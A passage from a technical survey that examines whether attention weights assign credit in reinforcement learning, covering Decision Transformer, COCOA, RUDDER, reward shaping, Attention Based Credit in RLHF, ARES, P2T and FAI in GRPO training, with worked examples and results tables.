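Chen and colleagues used a version of Key-to-Door from *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, with an empty room in place of the apples. They trained Decision Transformer on episodes of random actions, then prompted it to produce a successful episode by setting the desired return to 1. They compared it with simple imitation of the recorded actions and with CQL, a standard method that learns action values from recorded data.

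| Method | 1,000 random episodes | 10,000 random episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Imitating successful episodes only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Imitating all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Random actions | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The success rates don't show whether Decision Transformer assigns credit through attention, although Chen and colleagues present them as a test of long-term credit assignment. Imitating only the successful episodes worked about as well, and that method never estimates which step mattered. It discards the failed episodes and copies everything the successful agents did, which always includes picking up the key. Decision Transformer could succeed in much the same way, by learning which actions tend to appear in episodes with a return of 1.

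Chen and colleagues made the attention map with a modified model that wasn't given the desired return and was trained to predict the return as well as the actions. Its estimate of the chance of reward changed during the episode as the agent picked up the key or failed to, which is good evidence that the model used such events. The map overlays the weights from all time steps, so it doesn't show whether a large weight on the pickup helped the model predict the reward or the agent's next move.

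### Remembering and assigning credit

An agent may need to remember a moment even though nothing it did at that moment mattered. In Hung and colleagues' Passive Visual Match task, each episode begins with the agent already facing the coloured square. When the agent had to choose the matching colour at step 526, its read weights fell on the first few steps of the episode. Those steps were relevant to the choice, but the agent would have seen the square whatever it did, so none of its actions there deserved credit for finding it.

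*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) formally separates memory from credit assignment. A task's memory length is the number of recent steps needed to predict the next reward and observation as well as the full history would allow. Its credit assignment length is the number of steps before the total reward from the best action exceeds that from every other action. For picking up a key, this is the number of steps until the agent gets its reward at the door.

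Two versions of a T-shaped maze differ by one step in where the agent starts. In both, the agent walks along a corridor and has to turn up or down at the end, and a sign near the start shows which way to go. In the passive version, the agent starts at the sign. It has to remember the sign for the whole episode, but the credit assignment length is only one step because the agent gets a small penalty as soon as it falls behind schedule. In the active version, the agent starts one step to the right of the sign and has to step left to read it. This detour brings a reward only at the end of the episode.

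Ni and colleagues compared transformer agents with agents built on LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. In the passive maze, the transformer agents succeeded at every length up to 1,500 steps, while the LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. The transformer agents could remember for that long and were reaching the end of the corridor, so the remaining difficulty was learning that the step to the left was worth taking.

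Transformers helped with credit assignment over moderate delays and beat LSTMs at lengths of around 100 steps. Adding layers also helped at these lengths, but four layers were no better than two, and deeper models still failed to solve the longer mazes. A pixel-based version of Key-to-Door gave similar results.

These were small networks trained with standard algorithms, which do not use attention weights as credit, so the results don't test SECRET or Temporal Value Transport. They show that a network can use attention to retrieve a distant event even when its training algorithm cannot credit a distant action.

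The two mazes also show why an attention map can't establish whether an action deserves credit. In either maze, a good agent at the end of the corridor could put nearly all its attention weight on the moment it saw the sign. In the active maze the agent saw the sign because it stepped left, so that step deserves credit, but in the passive maze it was already where it could see the sign.

### Prediction and causation in recorded episodes

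A reward predictor can learn to use any input that helps it predict reward, even one that doesn't cause the reward. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door and get a reward, and the game shows a key icon on the screen from the moment the agent picks up the key. The predictor can then attend to the icon in the last frame instead of the pickup itself. Its attention weights would pass an erasure test, because removing the icon from the model's input would lower the predicted reward. But if the game stopped showing the icon, the agent would still have the key and could still open the door.

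Cropping the icon out of the picture, as Ferret and colleagues did with the switches, would push the model to attend to earlier steps. But a researcher has to know what is only evidence of the cause before hiding it. In a task whose causes are unknown, the researcher may crop too little and leave the icon in view, or crop too much and remove the pickup itself, which may shift the attention to another event that tends to accompany it.

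A predictor can also ignore a necessary action because every recorded episode contains it. Suppose an agent takes the key in all of 1,000 recorded episodes and reaches the door before time runs out in 600 of them. Taking the key doesn't distinguish the successful episodes from the failures, so the predictor can ignore it and attend only to the agent's progress towards the door. Yet the agent would have earned nothing without the key, so taking it raised its average reward by 0.6 per episode.

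This problem tends to grow as an agent improves. A beginner sometimes leaves the key behind, which gives the predictor failures to learn from, but an expert almost never does. More episodes from the expert would not help much, because the predictor needs episodes in which an agent leaves the key behind, ideally in otherwise similar circumstances.

### Credit as a change in probability

Other methods learn from recorded episodes too, but estimate how each action changed the chance of a later outcome. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from an outcome and ask how likely it is, looking back, that the agent took a particular action. They compare this with how often the policy takes the action anyway. By Bayes' rule,

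P(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s),

where y is a later state that the agent reached. The ratio is 1 if the action made no difference to reaching y, above 1 if it helped and below 1 if it hindered.

Meulemans and colleagues generalised this in a method called COCOA, short for Counterfactual Contribution Analysis. It replaces the later state with a rewarding outcome u, such as getting a treasure, and subtracts one from the ratio:

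w(s, a, u) = Σₖ P(Uₜ₊ₖ = u | s, a) / Σₖ P(Uₜ₊ₖ = u | s) − 1 = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1.

The sums run over all later steps. P(a | s, u) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later obtained u. A neural network can learn this probability from past episodes by predicting the action from the state and the outcome.

In the key-and-door example, suppose the policy takes the key half the time and always reaches the door. Every agent that got the reward had taken the key, so w is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for taking it and 0/0.5 − 1 = −1 for leaving it. Multiplying w by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.5 for taking the key. If the policy takes the key 99% of the time, w for taking it is about 0.0101 and the average reward is 0.99, so their product is 0.01. Both products match the advantages calculated earlier.

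This definition gives the key icon no credit, because COCOA compares actions available in the same state, and looking at the icon is not an action. Walking in a circle while the icon is on the screen doesn't change the agent's chance of reward, so w is zero.

If every episode contains the pickup, w is also zero for taking the key. But this zero has a clear meaning, because the comparison is with the policy's usual behaviour, and the policy always takes the key. For leaving the key, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is correctly undefined because no recorded episode shows what happens when the key is left.

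Meulemans and colleagues relate their coefficients to interventions on the action. Records can replace such interventions only if the state includes everything that influenced both the agent's choice and the reward. The hidden coin in the earlier example of the brass and steel keys violates this condition. The door always opens in the records, so w is zero for both keys, even though the choice of key affects the expected reward.

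### COCOA on a long track

Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a simplified Key-to-Door task set on a straight track. The agent can pick up a key at the first step, then passes apples of varying value, and at the end can open a door to a treasure if it has the key. The task is simple enough that the researchers could calculate the exact coefficients and separate flaws in a method from errors in the neural network's estimates of them.

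With 100 steps between the key and the door, COCOA with exact coefficients learned to get the treasure almost immediately and did as well as a method that had the exact action values. Hindsight credit assignment with exact coefficients was barely better than REINFORCE. When neural networks learned the coefficients, COCOA still needed fewer episodes than all the other methods tested, and its performance held up better as the track got longer.

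Hindsight credit assignment did badly because of a problem much like that of the key icon. The state at every apple records whether the agent has the key. Having the key means that the agent must have picked it up, so the method credits the pickup with reaching that state and counts the apple rewards towards it, although the agent would have got them anyway. In episodes without the key, the apples count against the pickup, so the errors cancel on average, but they add a great deal of noise.

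COCOA avoids this by working backward from the reward. Getting an apple is equally likely with or without the key, so the key's coefficient for the apple reward is zero. Meulemans and colleagues proved that hindsight credit assignment is no better than REINFORCE when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, which is nearly true of many tasks with detailed images.

The choice of outcome matters for COCOA too. In a test where the treasure had the same value as one kind of apple, the version that identifies outcomes by their reward value did noticeably worse. A version that uses learned features of the rewarding object still did well, because those features distinguish the treasure from the apple. If rewards vary continuously, each state may have its own reward value, and identifying outcomes by reward then has the same problem as using overly detailed states.

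### Skill and luck

In most of these tests, the agent's actions determine whether it gets the delayed reward. Credit is harder to estimate when chance also affects the reward. Li and colleagues argue that learned sequence models, including SECRET and Decision Transformer, fail to separate the agent's influence from randomness in the environment.

Li and colleagues rated 15 methods against criteria such as giving no credit to actions that have no effect and some credit to every action that has one. They based the ratings on an example task in which only the first of 100 actions matters and the rewards are very noisy. They judged that the attention weights of SECRET and Decision Transformer failed all four of their causal criteria. In Triggers, the record of the episode fully determines the reward, which may explain why SECRET's results there look inconsistent with this judgment. The ratings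 for the two attention methods rest on analysis alone, since Li and colleagues did not include either method in their training experiments.

Those experiments did include hindsight credit assignment and COCOA. One task was a 100-step version of Li and colleagues' earlier example with a skill branch and a luck branch. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches end with the same observation, so the final state doesn't indicate whether the agent succeeded by skill. Several existing methods matched or outperformed Li and colleagues' method without added noise, but theirs outperformed all the others when there was noise in every reward.

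The same difficulty arises with language model agents. Zhang describes HCAPO, a 2026 method that evaluates each turn after the episode ends, using the full episode, and warns that knowing the outcome does not separate luck from causal contribution. Li and colleagues separate the two by reusing the original random events in their simulations wherever the simulated episode still matches the real one. This requires a simulator that they can reset to any earlier state.

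## Learning gains from spreading a delayed reward by attention

Researchers often lack a simulator that can return to any earlier state, so many test attention weights less directly. They spread a delayed reward across the steps according to the weights and check whether the agent learns faster. Faster learning is useful in itself, but accurate credit is only one of its possible causes.

### Reward redistribution

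Reward redistribution replaces one delayed reward with smaller rewards spread over earlier steps. Suppose an episode ends with a reward R, and a method pays step t the share wₜR, where the weights wₜ sum to one. Without discounting, the new return is

Σₜ wₜR = R Σₜ wₜ = R.

This holds for any weights that sum to one. A researcher could put all the weight on the first step, spread it evenly or draw the weights at random for each episode, and no episode's return would change. Every policy would keep its expected return, so the best policies would still be the best. Preserving the return is therefore not evidence that the weights are right.

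The equality does not hold when rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps is worth about 0.35 at the start, so moving it to the first step nearly triples its value.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues proved in *RUDDER* (2019) that redistribution keeps the optimal policies, and also worked out which redistribution makes learning easiest. It gives each step an expected reward equal to the change in action value,

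Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

and gives the first step its own action value. After any action, the expected future reward is then zero, so the agent can judge the action from its immediate reward alone. In the key-and-door example, the whole reward moves from the door to taking the key, because an agent with the key is certain to succeed.

Attention weights cannot always match this ideal, because action values can fall. Suppose a language model writes a three-token answer that scores 1, and the action values of its tokens are 0.9, 0.3 and 1.0. The ideal rewards are 0.9, −0.6 and 0.7. Attention weights are non-negative, so they cannot turn a score of 1 into a reward of −0.6 for the second token.

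RUDDER approximates the ideal by return decomposition. An LSTM reads the episode and predicts its total return at every step, and each step's reward is the change from the previous prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 1 when the agent takes the key, that step gets a reward of 0.5. RUDDER adds any part of the return that the predictions missed to the reward at the end of the episode, so the rewards still sum to the actual return.

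Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred differences between predictions because measures that use information from later in the episode tend to produce noisy rewards. The key icon lets a network make predictions without using the pickup, so they fed the network the differences between consecutive steps. For Atari games, they used the current frame and the difference between two frames.

PPO, a standard training algorithm, learned faster on average with RUDDER in 32 of 52 Atari games and without it in the other 20. The gains were much larger in four games selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, where about 200 frames separate the first relevant action from the reward, the average score rose from 56 to 192.

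### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping keeps the original reward and adds extra ones. Careless additions can spoil a task, since an agent that earns a point for each visit to a tile may keep returning to the tile and never go to the door. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra

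F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, most of these terms cancel over an episode, so the new return is the old return plus the final potential minus the initial one (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022). The agent's policy does not affect the initial state. In finite episodes, the final potential must also be zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes to Grześ (2017).

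Even a mistaken potential is harmless under these conditions. Suppose a designer wrongly believes the blue tile beside the key is valuable. The potential becomes 1 once the agent steps on the tile and drops back to 0 when the episode ends. An agent that steps on the tile and leaves the key gains a point and later loses it, so its return is still 0. If the potential stayed at 1 at the end, the agent would keep the point, and stepping on the tile would be worth as much as opening the door.

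A potential that depends only on the state also leaves the correct credit unchanged. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states that, under the best policy, shaping lowers every action value in a state by Φ(s). The state's value falls by the same amount, so the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) stays the same. Shaping can still help an agent whose value estimates are poor.

The guarantee breaks more easily when the potential depends on anything besides the state. If it also depends on the action, the agent has to add the potential back before choosing an action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting rewards into potentials that depend on the state, the action and the time. In 2022, other researchers showed that the conversion could change the optimal policy.

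### Attention Based Credit

Many language models are trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The language model is then trained to write responses that score well, but it gets a score only when a response is finished. The reward model is usually a transformer, so it already computes attention weights when it scores a response. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) used these weights to spread the score over the response with almost no extra computation.

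Their method, Attention Based Credit, uses the last layer of the reward model. It takes the attention weights from the final position, where the model computes the score, and averages them over the heads. It then keeps only the weights on the tokens of the response and rescales them to sum to one. If αₜ is the weight on token t and r is the score, the basic version pays the token αₜr and still pays the full r at the end. A second version mixes the two:

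- each token gets βαₜr;
- the last token also gets (1 − β)r.

The setting β lies between 0 and 1. The rewards add up to 2r in the basic version and to r in the second.

Chan and colleagues reason that the attention map shows which tokens the model focuses on when it predicts the reward, so those tokens should get a larger share of the reward. This argument infers a token's relevance from its attention weight, which can be unreliable in a deep network because of mixing between positions and attention sinks. Dropping the prompt removes a sink at the prompt's first token but not one inside the response.

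### The proof of optimality

To show that the method keeps the optimal policy, Chan and colleagues treat it as potential-based shaping. They define the potential of a partly written response as the score times the attention so far:

Φ(sₜ) = r(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₜ).

Adding a token raises this by exactly αₜr, so the extra reward appears to have the required form.

However, the state contains only the prompt and the text written so far, while r and the weights come from the finished response. The same opening could therefore have two different potentials, depending on whether the response ends well or badly. Chan and colleagues write the potential as if the state determined the ending, which is true if the model always chooses the most likely token. They suggest taking an average when the model samples its tokens, but they calculate the rewards from the score and weights of the actual response.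 The potential also ends at r instead of zero.

The total reward still ranks responses correctly, for the simpler reason that the basic version doubles every response's return and the mixed version leaves it unchanged. The ranking is correct even when β = 1 and the last token gets no separate reward, a case where Chan and colleagues say their proposition would not hold.

A correct ranking of whole responses does not guarantee correct learning. Training algorithms usually credit an action only with rewards from that step onwards, because an action cannot normally affect earlier rewards. Attention Based Credit breaks this assumption, because the last token affects both the score and the attention weights on all the tokens before it.

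Suppose a response has two tokens, and the last one is either A or B. With β = 1, the payments might be:

| Last token | Score | Weight on last token | Reward for first token | Reward for last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The response ending in A has the higher score, but B earns more at the moment of choice. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because the model chooses between A and B in the same state, so the baseline is the same for both. An algorithm that counts only rewards from the current token onwards would therefore learn to write B. In this example, A earns more than B at that point only if β is below about 0.48.

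The outcome also depends on the reward model's zero point. Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so subtracting 1 from every score changes no preference. A would then score 0 and B −0.2. The last token would earn 0 for A and −0.18 for B, so the update would now favour A.

In *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019) had already derived a condition that rules out this error. The reward for a step may depend on the whole history up to that step, but not on later states or actions. Attention weights from a finished response violate this condition.

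### Which token gets the most

The token with the most attention does not always get the most credit. Suppose a three-token response scores 1 and its attention weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The table shows the total reward from each token onwards, before the algorithm subtracts any baseline. The attention column again uses β = 1.

| Token | Attention weight | Reward only at the end | Uniform reward | Attention-weighted reward |
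|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

The second token has six times the weight of the first but gets a slightly smaller total. With a positive score, the total can only fall along the response, whatever the weights are. A large weight produces a large drop after its token, here from 0.9 to 0.3.

PPO, which Chan and colleagues used, then subtracts a learned estimate of the reward still to come. The remainder for each token depends on how the score and the weights differ from what the estimate predicted. If every response had the same score and weights, an accurate estimate would leave zero for every token, however much attention it got.

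### Attention against a uniform reward

Chan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, which gives the whole score at the end, and with a uniform reward, which splits the score equally among the tokens. The uniform reward is an important control because it is just as dense as the attention-weighted reward but contains no information about which tokens mattered.

The experiments covered three tasks. GPT-2, a small language model, learned to write positive film reviews. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, learned to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to give helpful answers. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals. This average reflects the speed of learning as well as the final result.

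| Task | Attention | End of response only | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

The film reviews give the best evidence that it matters where the reward is placed. On that task, spreading the reward uniformly did worse than giving it all at the end, and spreading it by attention did much better than both. In dialogue, the uniform reward produced 0.66 of the 0.77 gain over ordinary training. For summaries, the intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance.

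Rewarding every token can help even when the reward is spread evenly. Chan and colleagues made the model write reviews of various lengths, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. At the longer lengths, ordinary training became unstable and some runs collapsed, but every method that gave reward at each token stayed stable, including the uniform one. The ordinary runs that succeeded did about as well as ordinary training had on short reviews. The researchers did not search extensively for better training settings, which might have prevented some of the failures.

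Another variant used attention weights from the language model being trained instead of the reward model's. It did slightly better than the uniform reward on film reviews and about as well as ordinary training, though the runs overlapped a good deal. The reward model's weights worked better, so they probably carried some information about the reward and did not merely separate content words from filler.

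In another test on film reviews, the average reward rose steadily as β increased and peaked near β = 1, where the risk of favouring the wrong token is greatest. The gains on this task outweighed any harm from that risk.

In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers to the ordinary model's 69% of the time. Chan and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the uniform reward. Since training with the uniform reward gave most of the gain in reward on this task, the 69% may mostly reflect more frequent rewards rather than the use of attention.

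They also warn that every token's reward has the same sign as the score, so the good and bad parts of a mixed response are either all rewarded or all penalized. They expect mixed responses to score close to zero, which would keep these misplaced rewards small. But training a reward model on comparisons doesn't fix where zero falls, so a mixed response could also have a large score. They suggest attribution methods that can detect negative contributions but require more computation.

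### ARES and the value vectors

*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Holmes and Chi, 2025) uses the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Its method, ARES, trains a transformer with one layer and one head to predict the return of a recorded episode. To get the reward for a step, ARES sets every attention weight in the last row to zero except that step's, then runs the rest of the network as usual. It does not rescale the remaining weight, so a step with a weight of 0.05 contributes 0.05 times its value vector.

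This is close to the additive contribution αᵢvᵢ, and it can be negative. In the earlier three-step example, the head's contributions were 0.07, 0.50 and −0.20, so ARES would rank the second step first even though the first step has 70% of the weight.

The rewards ARES assigns need not add up to the return. Suppose the rest of the network always adds 2 to the head's output. The full prediction is then 2.37, but keeping one weight at a time gives 2.07, 2.50 and 1.80, which add up to 6.37 because ARES includes the 2 in the reward at every step. Holmes and Chi acknowledge that their method has no guarantee about the optimal policy and say that only its practical results justify it.

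A positive reward at every step can change what the agent learns. In the grid world CliffWalking, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. Holmes and Chi point out that if shaping gives a positive reward to a state other than the goal, the agent may keep moving into that state forever.

The experiments tested ARES with 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. In each, the original reward arrived only at the end of the episode, and the agent trained only on the ARES rewards. During training, the agent looked up the recorded state and action closest to its own and received the reward stored for them.

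One set of recordings came from agents acting at random and was often small, with 200 episodes for the pole-balancing task CartPole and 2,000 steps for several simulated robots. Rewards from these recordings beat the delayed reward in seven combinations, did about as well in four and worse in two. The other set came from agents as they learned, from early failures to expert play. In ten combinations, agents trained with ARES on these recordings came fairly close to those that received the original reward at every step.

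Some of the gains may have come from rewarding agents for making episodes last longer. The three weak results with recordings of learning agents all came from HalfCheetah and Swimmer, two simulated robots whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. A constant positive reward at every step would teach an agent nothing in those tasks. In CartPole and several of the other robot tasks, an episode ends early if the pole or the robot falls, so the same reward would teach an agent to prevent the fall, even though it doesn't identify which actions are useful.

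This cannot explain everything, because ARES did well on Swimmer with one of the two learning algorithms. Holmes and Chi attribute the other algorithm's weak Swimmer result to the recordings, which came from an agent that performed the task poorly. A comparison with a constant reward would help settle this, but their baselines do not include one.

### Predicting a reward for each step

Some researchers use attention inside the reward predictor without treating the attention weights as shares of the reward. The network outputs a reward for each step, and training adjusts these outputs until they add up to the episode's return. A step can therefore get a negative reward, or a large reward despite a small attention weight.

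Liu and colleagues built a predictor of this kind with a causal mask, so that each predicted reward depends only on the current and earlier steps. The network also computes an importance between 0 and 1 for each step, and these values don't have to sum to one as softmax weights do. It multiplies the step's vector by this importance, and a final layer turns the result into a reward. When the predicted rewards don't add up to the true return, the training algorithm credits the difference to every action, which removes the bias that a poor predictor would cause.

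They tested the method on simulated robots whose reward came only at the end. After 5 million steps, a two-legged walker scored 3,217, compared with 266 for PPO with the delayed reward, and a one-legged hopper scored 1,462, compared with 437. On the walker, they also replaced the transformer with an LSTM and with a simple network that processes each step separately. The transformer did best, but both replacements still beat PPO with the delayed reward, so spreading the reward helped even without attention.

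*Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) extended the approach to teams of agents that share one reward. Its method, AREL, applies attention first over time, with a causal mask, and then between agents at the same time step. Further layers turn the result into a reward for each step. A penalty on the variance of these rewards keeps the predictor from assigning all the reward to a few steps.

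On three cooperative tasks with 15 agents, AREL earned higher average rewards than RUDDER, uniform redistribution, and Liu and colleagues' method. It also had the highest win rate on two of three maps in the strategy game StarCraft and about matched Liu and colleagues' method on the third. Uniform redistribution sometimes did as well as AREL when the agents had to spread out over several landmarks, but its results varied much more.

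These comparisons suggest that placement matters, but they do not test the attention weights, since AREL's rewards come from later layers. The variance penalty also pulls AREL towards a uniform reward. Xiao and colleagues varied the penalty on only one task, where the agents did much worse both without it and when it was extremely strong.

*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives attention weights a more direct meaning. Its model predicts a reward for each step, multiplies it by an attention weight, and adds up the results. The weights always average one across a sequence. The researchers created the delayed rewards from known step rewards, so they could check whether the weights matched the rule they had used.

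In a simulated four-legged robot, the attention weights stayed near one when the delayed reward was a plain sum of the step rewards. When that reward depended mostly on the best steps, the weights peaked at the steps with the highest true rewards. The weights captured how an evaluator combines the steps, but they did not assign credit to actions. If a robot gets its highest reward while landing a jump, the weight peaks at the landing, although the push-off may deserve the credit.

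### P2T: gradients instead of attention

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, spread a reward over tokens without using attention weights. They start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution. Their method, P2T, measures a token's importance by how the step's score would change if the token were replaced with a neutral one.

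Running the reward model again for every token would be slow, so P2T estimates all the changes at once from the gradient. If eᵢ is the vector for token i when it enters the network and e₀ is the vector for the neutral token, the estimated effect is

Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e₀),

where ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to eᵢ. This measures relevance to the reward model more directly than an attention weight does, because it follows every path through the network. It is still an approximation, since the gradient describes small changes and replacing a token is a large one.

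P2T then divides the size of each effect by the total for the step, which gives weights wᵢ that sum to one. If the step's score is R, each token gets

R + ηwᵢR,

with η usually 0.5. For a step with a score of 1 and weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens get 1.05, 1.30 and 1.15. The algorithm adds each reward directly to that token's own training signal, without summing over later tokens. Unlike in Attention Based Credit, the token with the largest weight therefore gets the most.

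Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model for mathematics, and averaged its accuracy over seven sets of problems.

| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 48.0 |
| Final answer and step scores | 50.6 |
| Final answer, step scores and token shares | 53.8 |
| The same, with the signs of the effects kept | 52.6 |

The second row is a control that uses the process reward model without token attribution. The step scores account for 2.6 points of the total 5.8-point gain, and the token shares account for the other 3.2.

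The token shares add very little reward. In a 100-token step with a score of 1, each token gets 1 for the step and an average of 0.005 more. The method in the third row gives more of this extra reward to influential tokens, but it also gives more per token in short steps, because the extra 0.5 is split among fewer tokens. Dividing the extra reward equally within each step would separate the two effects, but Wu and colleagues do not report that test.

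In another test, they used the marker that ends a response as the neutral token, and accuracy fell to 50.3%, slightly below training with no token shares. The shares still summed to one within each step, so uneven rewards alone did not produce the gain, and it evidently mattered which tokens got the larger shares.

The result with signs is harder to reconcile with accurate credit. When P2T ignores signs, a token that lowered the score of a good step gets extra reward for its influence. Keeping the signs should correct this, but it reduced the trained model's accuracy by 1.2 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative effects within a step may be unbalanced.

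### Separating density from placement

Spreading the same total reward evenly shows how much a denser reward helps. Attention-weighted rewards are also uneven, and they may be larger at certain positions or for tokens that matter.

Shuffling the weights within each response would leave them just as uneven but no longer tied to particular tokens. In the three-token example, a shuffle might give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the total reward from each token onwards would become 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. If shuffled weights trained a model as well as the real ones, the gain could not come from crediting the right tokens.

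Shuffling the weights also removes any preference for early or late positions. A second control keeps that preference by giving each position its average weight over many responses of the same length. If the reward model always attends mostly to the end of a response, this control would reproduce the timing of the rewards without using any information about the words. Chan and colleagues compared attention with uniform rewards and with another model's attention, but used neither control.

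Beating all the controls would show that the weights put reward where it helps learning, but those places could still differ from the ones that deserve credit. For text, a researcher can estimate a token's credit separately with Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, which samples repeated completions from just before the token and from just after it. The change in average score between the two sets could serve as a reference for judging the token's reward, and it would not depend on how fast any model learns.

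## Attention as token credit in training reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. Sampling repeated completions at every token takes a lot of compute, and the usual training method for these models doesn't do it. A program checks the final answer, and the training algorithm gives every token in the response the same credit. Some researchers use the model's own attention weights to give certain tokens more credit.

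### How GRPO assigns credit

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. For each problem, the model writes a group of G responses, and the checker gives response i a score rᵢ. The algorithm then computes the response's advantage from the scores of the whole group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

The group average replaces the learned value estimate that PPO needs. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

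GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. Zhang cites an average of about 23,000 tokens per response for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a 2025 mathematics competition. A wrong response of that length may contain thousands of sound tokens and one mistake, and GRPO penalises them all equally. As with REINFORCE, these errors in credit average out over many responses, but finer credit could make learning faster.

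Tokens with equal advantages get different updates if the model gave them different probabilities. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives that an update changes the chosen token's score, before the softmax, roughly in proportion to Â(1 − p), where Â is the token's advantage and p is its probability. A token with a probability of 99% gets an update of 0.01Â, and one with a probability of 50% gets 0.5Â. Less probable tokens therefore already get larger updates. If a method selects more of these tokens than a random choice would, scaling up their advantages also makes the overall update larger.

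### Local heads, global heads and anchors

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) look for tokens that later tokens in the response keep attending to. They first calculate how far back each attention head attends on average. A head that puts a weight of 0.9 on the previous token and 0.1 on a token 50 positions back has an average distance of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9. They sort all heads by this distance and call, for example, the lowest 30% local and the highest 30% global.

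The global heads supply a score called Future Attention Influence, or FAI. For a token at position s,

FAI(s) = the average of ᾱₜₛ over positions t from s + 10 to s + 100,

where ᾱₜₛ is the weight that position t puts on position s, averaged over the global heads. Tokens with high scores are called anchors. The formula gives no score to the last ten tokens of a response, where the final answer often is, because no later token is far enough away.

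The local heads supply a second score, which measures how far back the model attends within a ten-token window. It peaks where a new phrase begins, and Li and colleagues call the tokens at these peaks preplan tokens. They describe a rhythm in which a preplan token opens a phrase and an anchor coincides with it or follows it. On 70 school mathematics problems, 52.5% of the FAI peaks fell at or just after a preplan peak, compared with 36.9% by chance, so the rhythm is only a tendency.

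During training, one extra pass through the model provides attention weights from five middle layers. The method selects the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI and multiplies their advantages by 1.5. In the earlier example, an anchor's advantage becomes 2.60 in a correct response and −0.87 in a wrong one. Another scheme does the same for preplan tokens. A combined scheme uses both scores, and if an anchor is almost entirely predictable from the words just before it, part of its bonus goes to the preplan token that began the phrase.

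Attention Based Credit takes its attention weights from a model that predicts the reward, but FAI takes them from the model that writes the response. FAI's calculation doesn't involve the reward. The checker determines whether a token's credit is positive or negative, and attention affects only its size.

Li and colleagues write that the training objective stays the same, but the scaling can change what the model learns, because FAI depends on the text that comes after a token. Suppose half of all responses are correct, so the advantages are 1 and −1, and the model chooses between two words that have no effect on the answer. Correct responses happen to refer back to the first word more often, so it gets a factor of 1.5 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. Its average signal is then

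0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25,

instead of zero. If the second word always gets a factor of 1, the model learns to prefer the first word although it does not help.

### What the training gains depend on

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They also trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics and averaged each model's scores over five benchmarks. As controls, they scaled the advantages of randomly chosen tokens in one run and of high-entropy tokens, where the model was most uncertain what to write next, in another. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

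| Tokens with larger advantages | Countdown | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Mathematics, 4B, long responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 55.0 | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| High-entropy | 57.7 | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Highly attended (FAI) | 60.4 | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Preplan | 59.9 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
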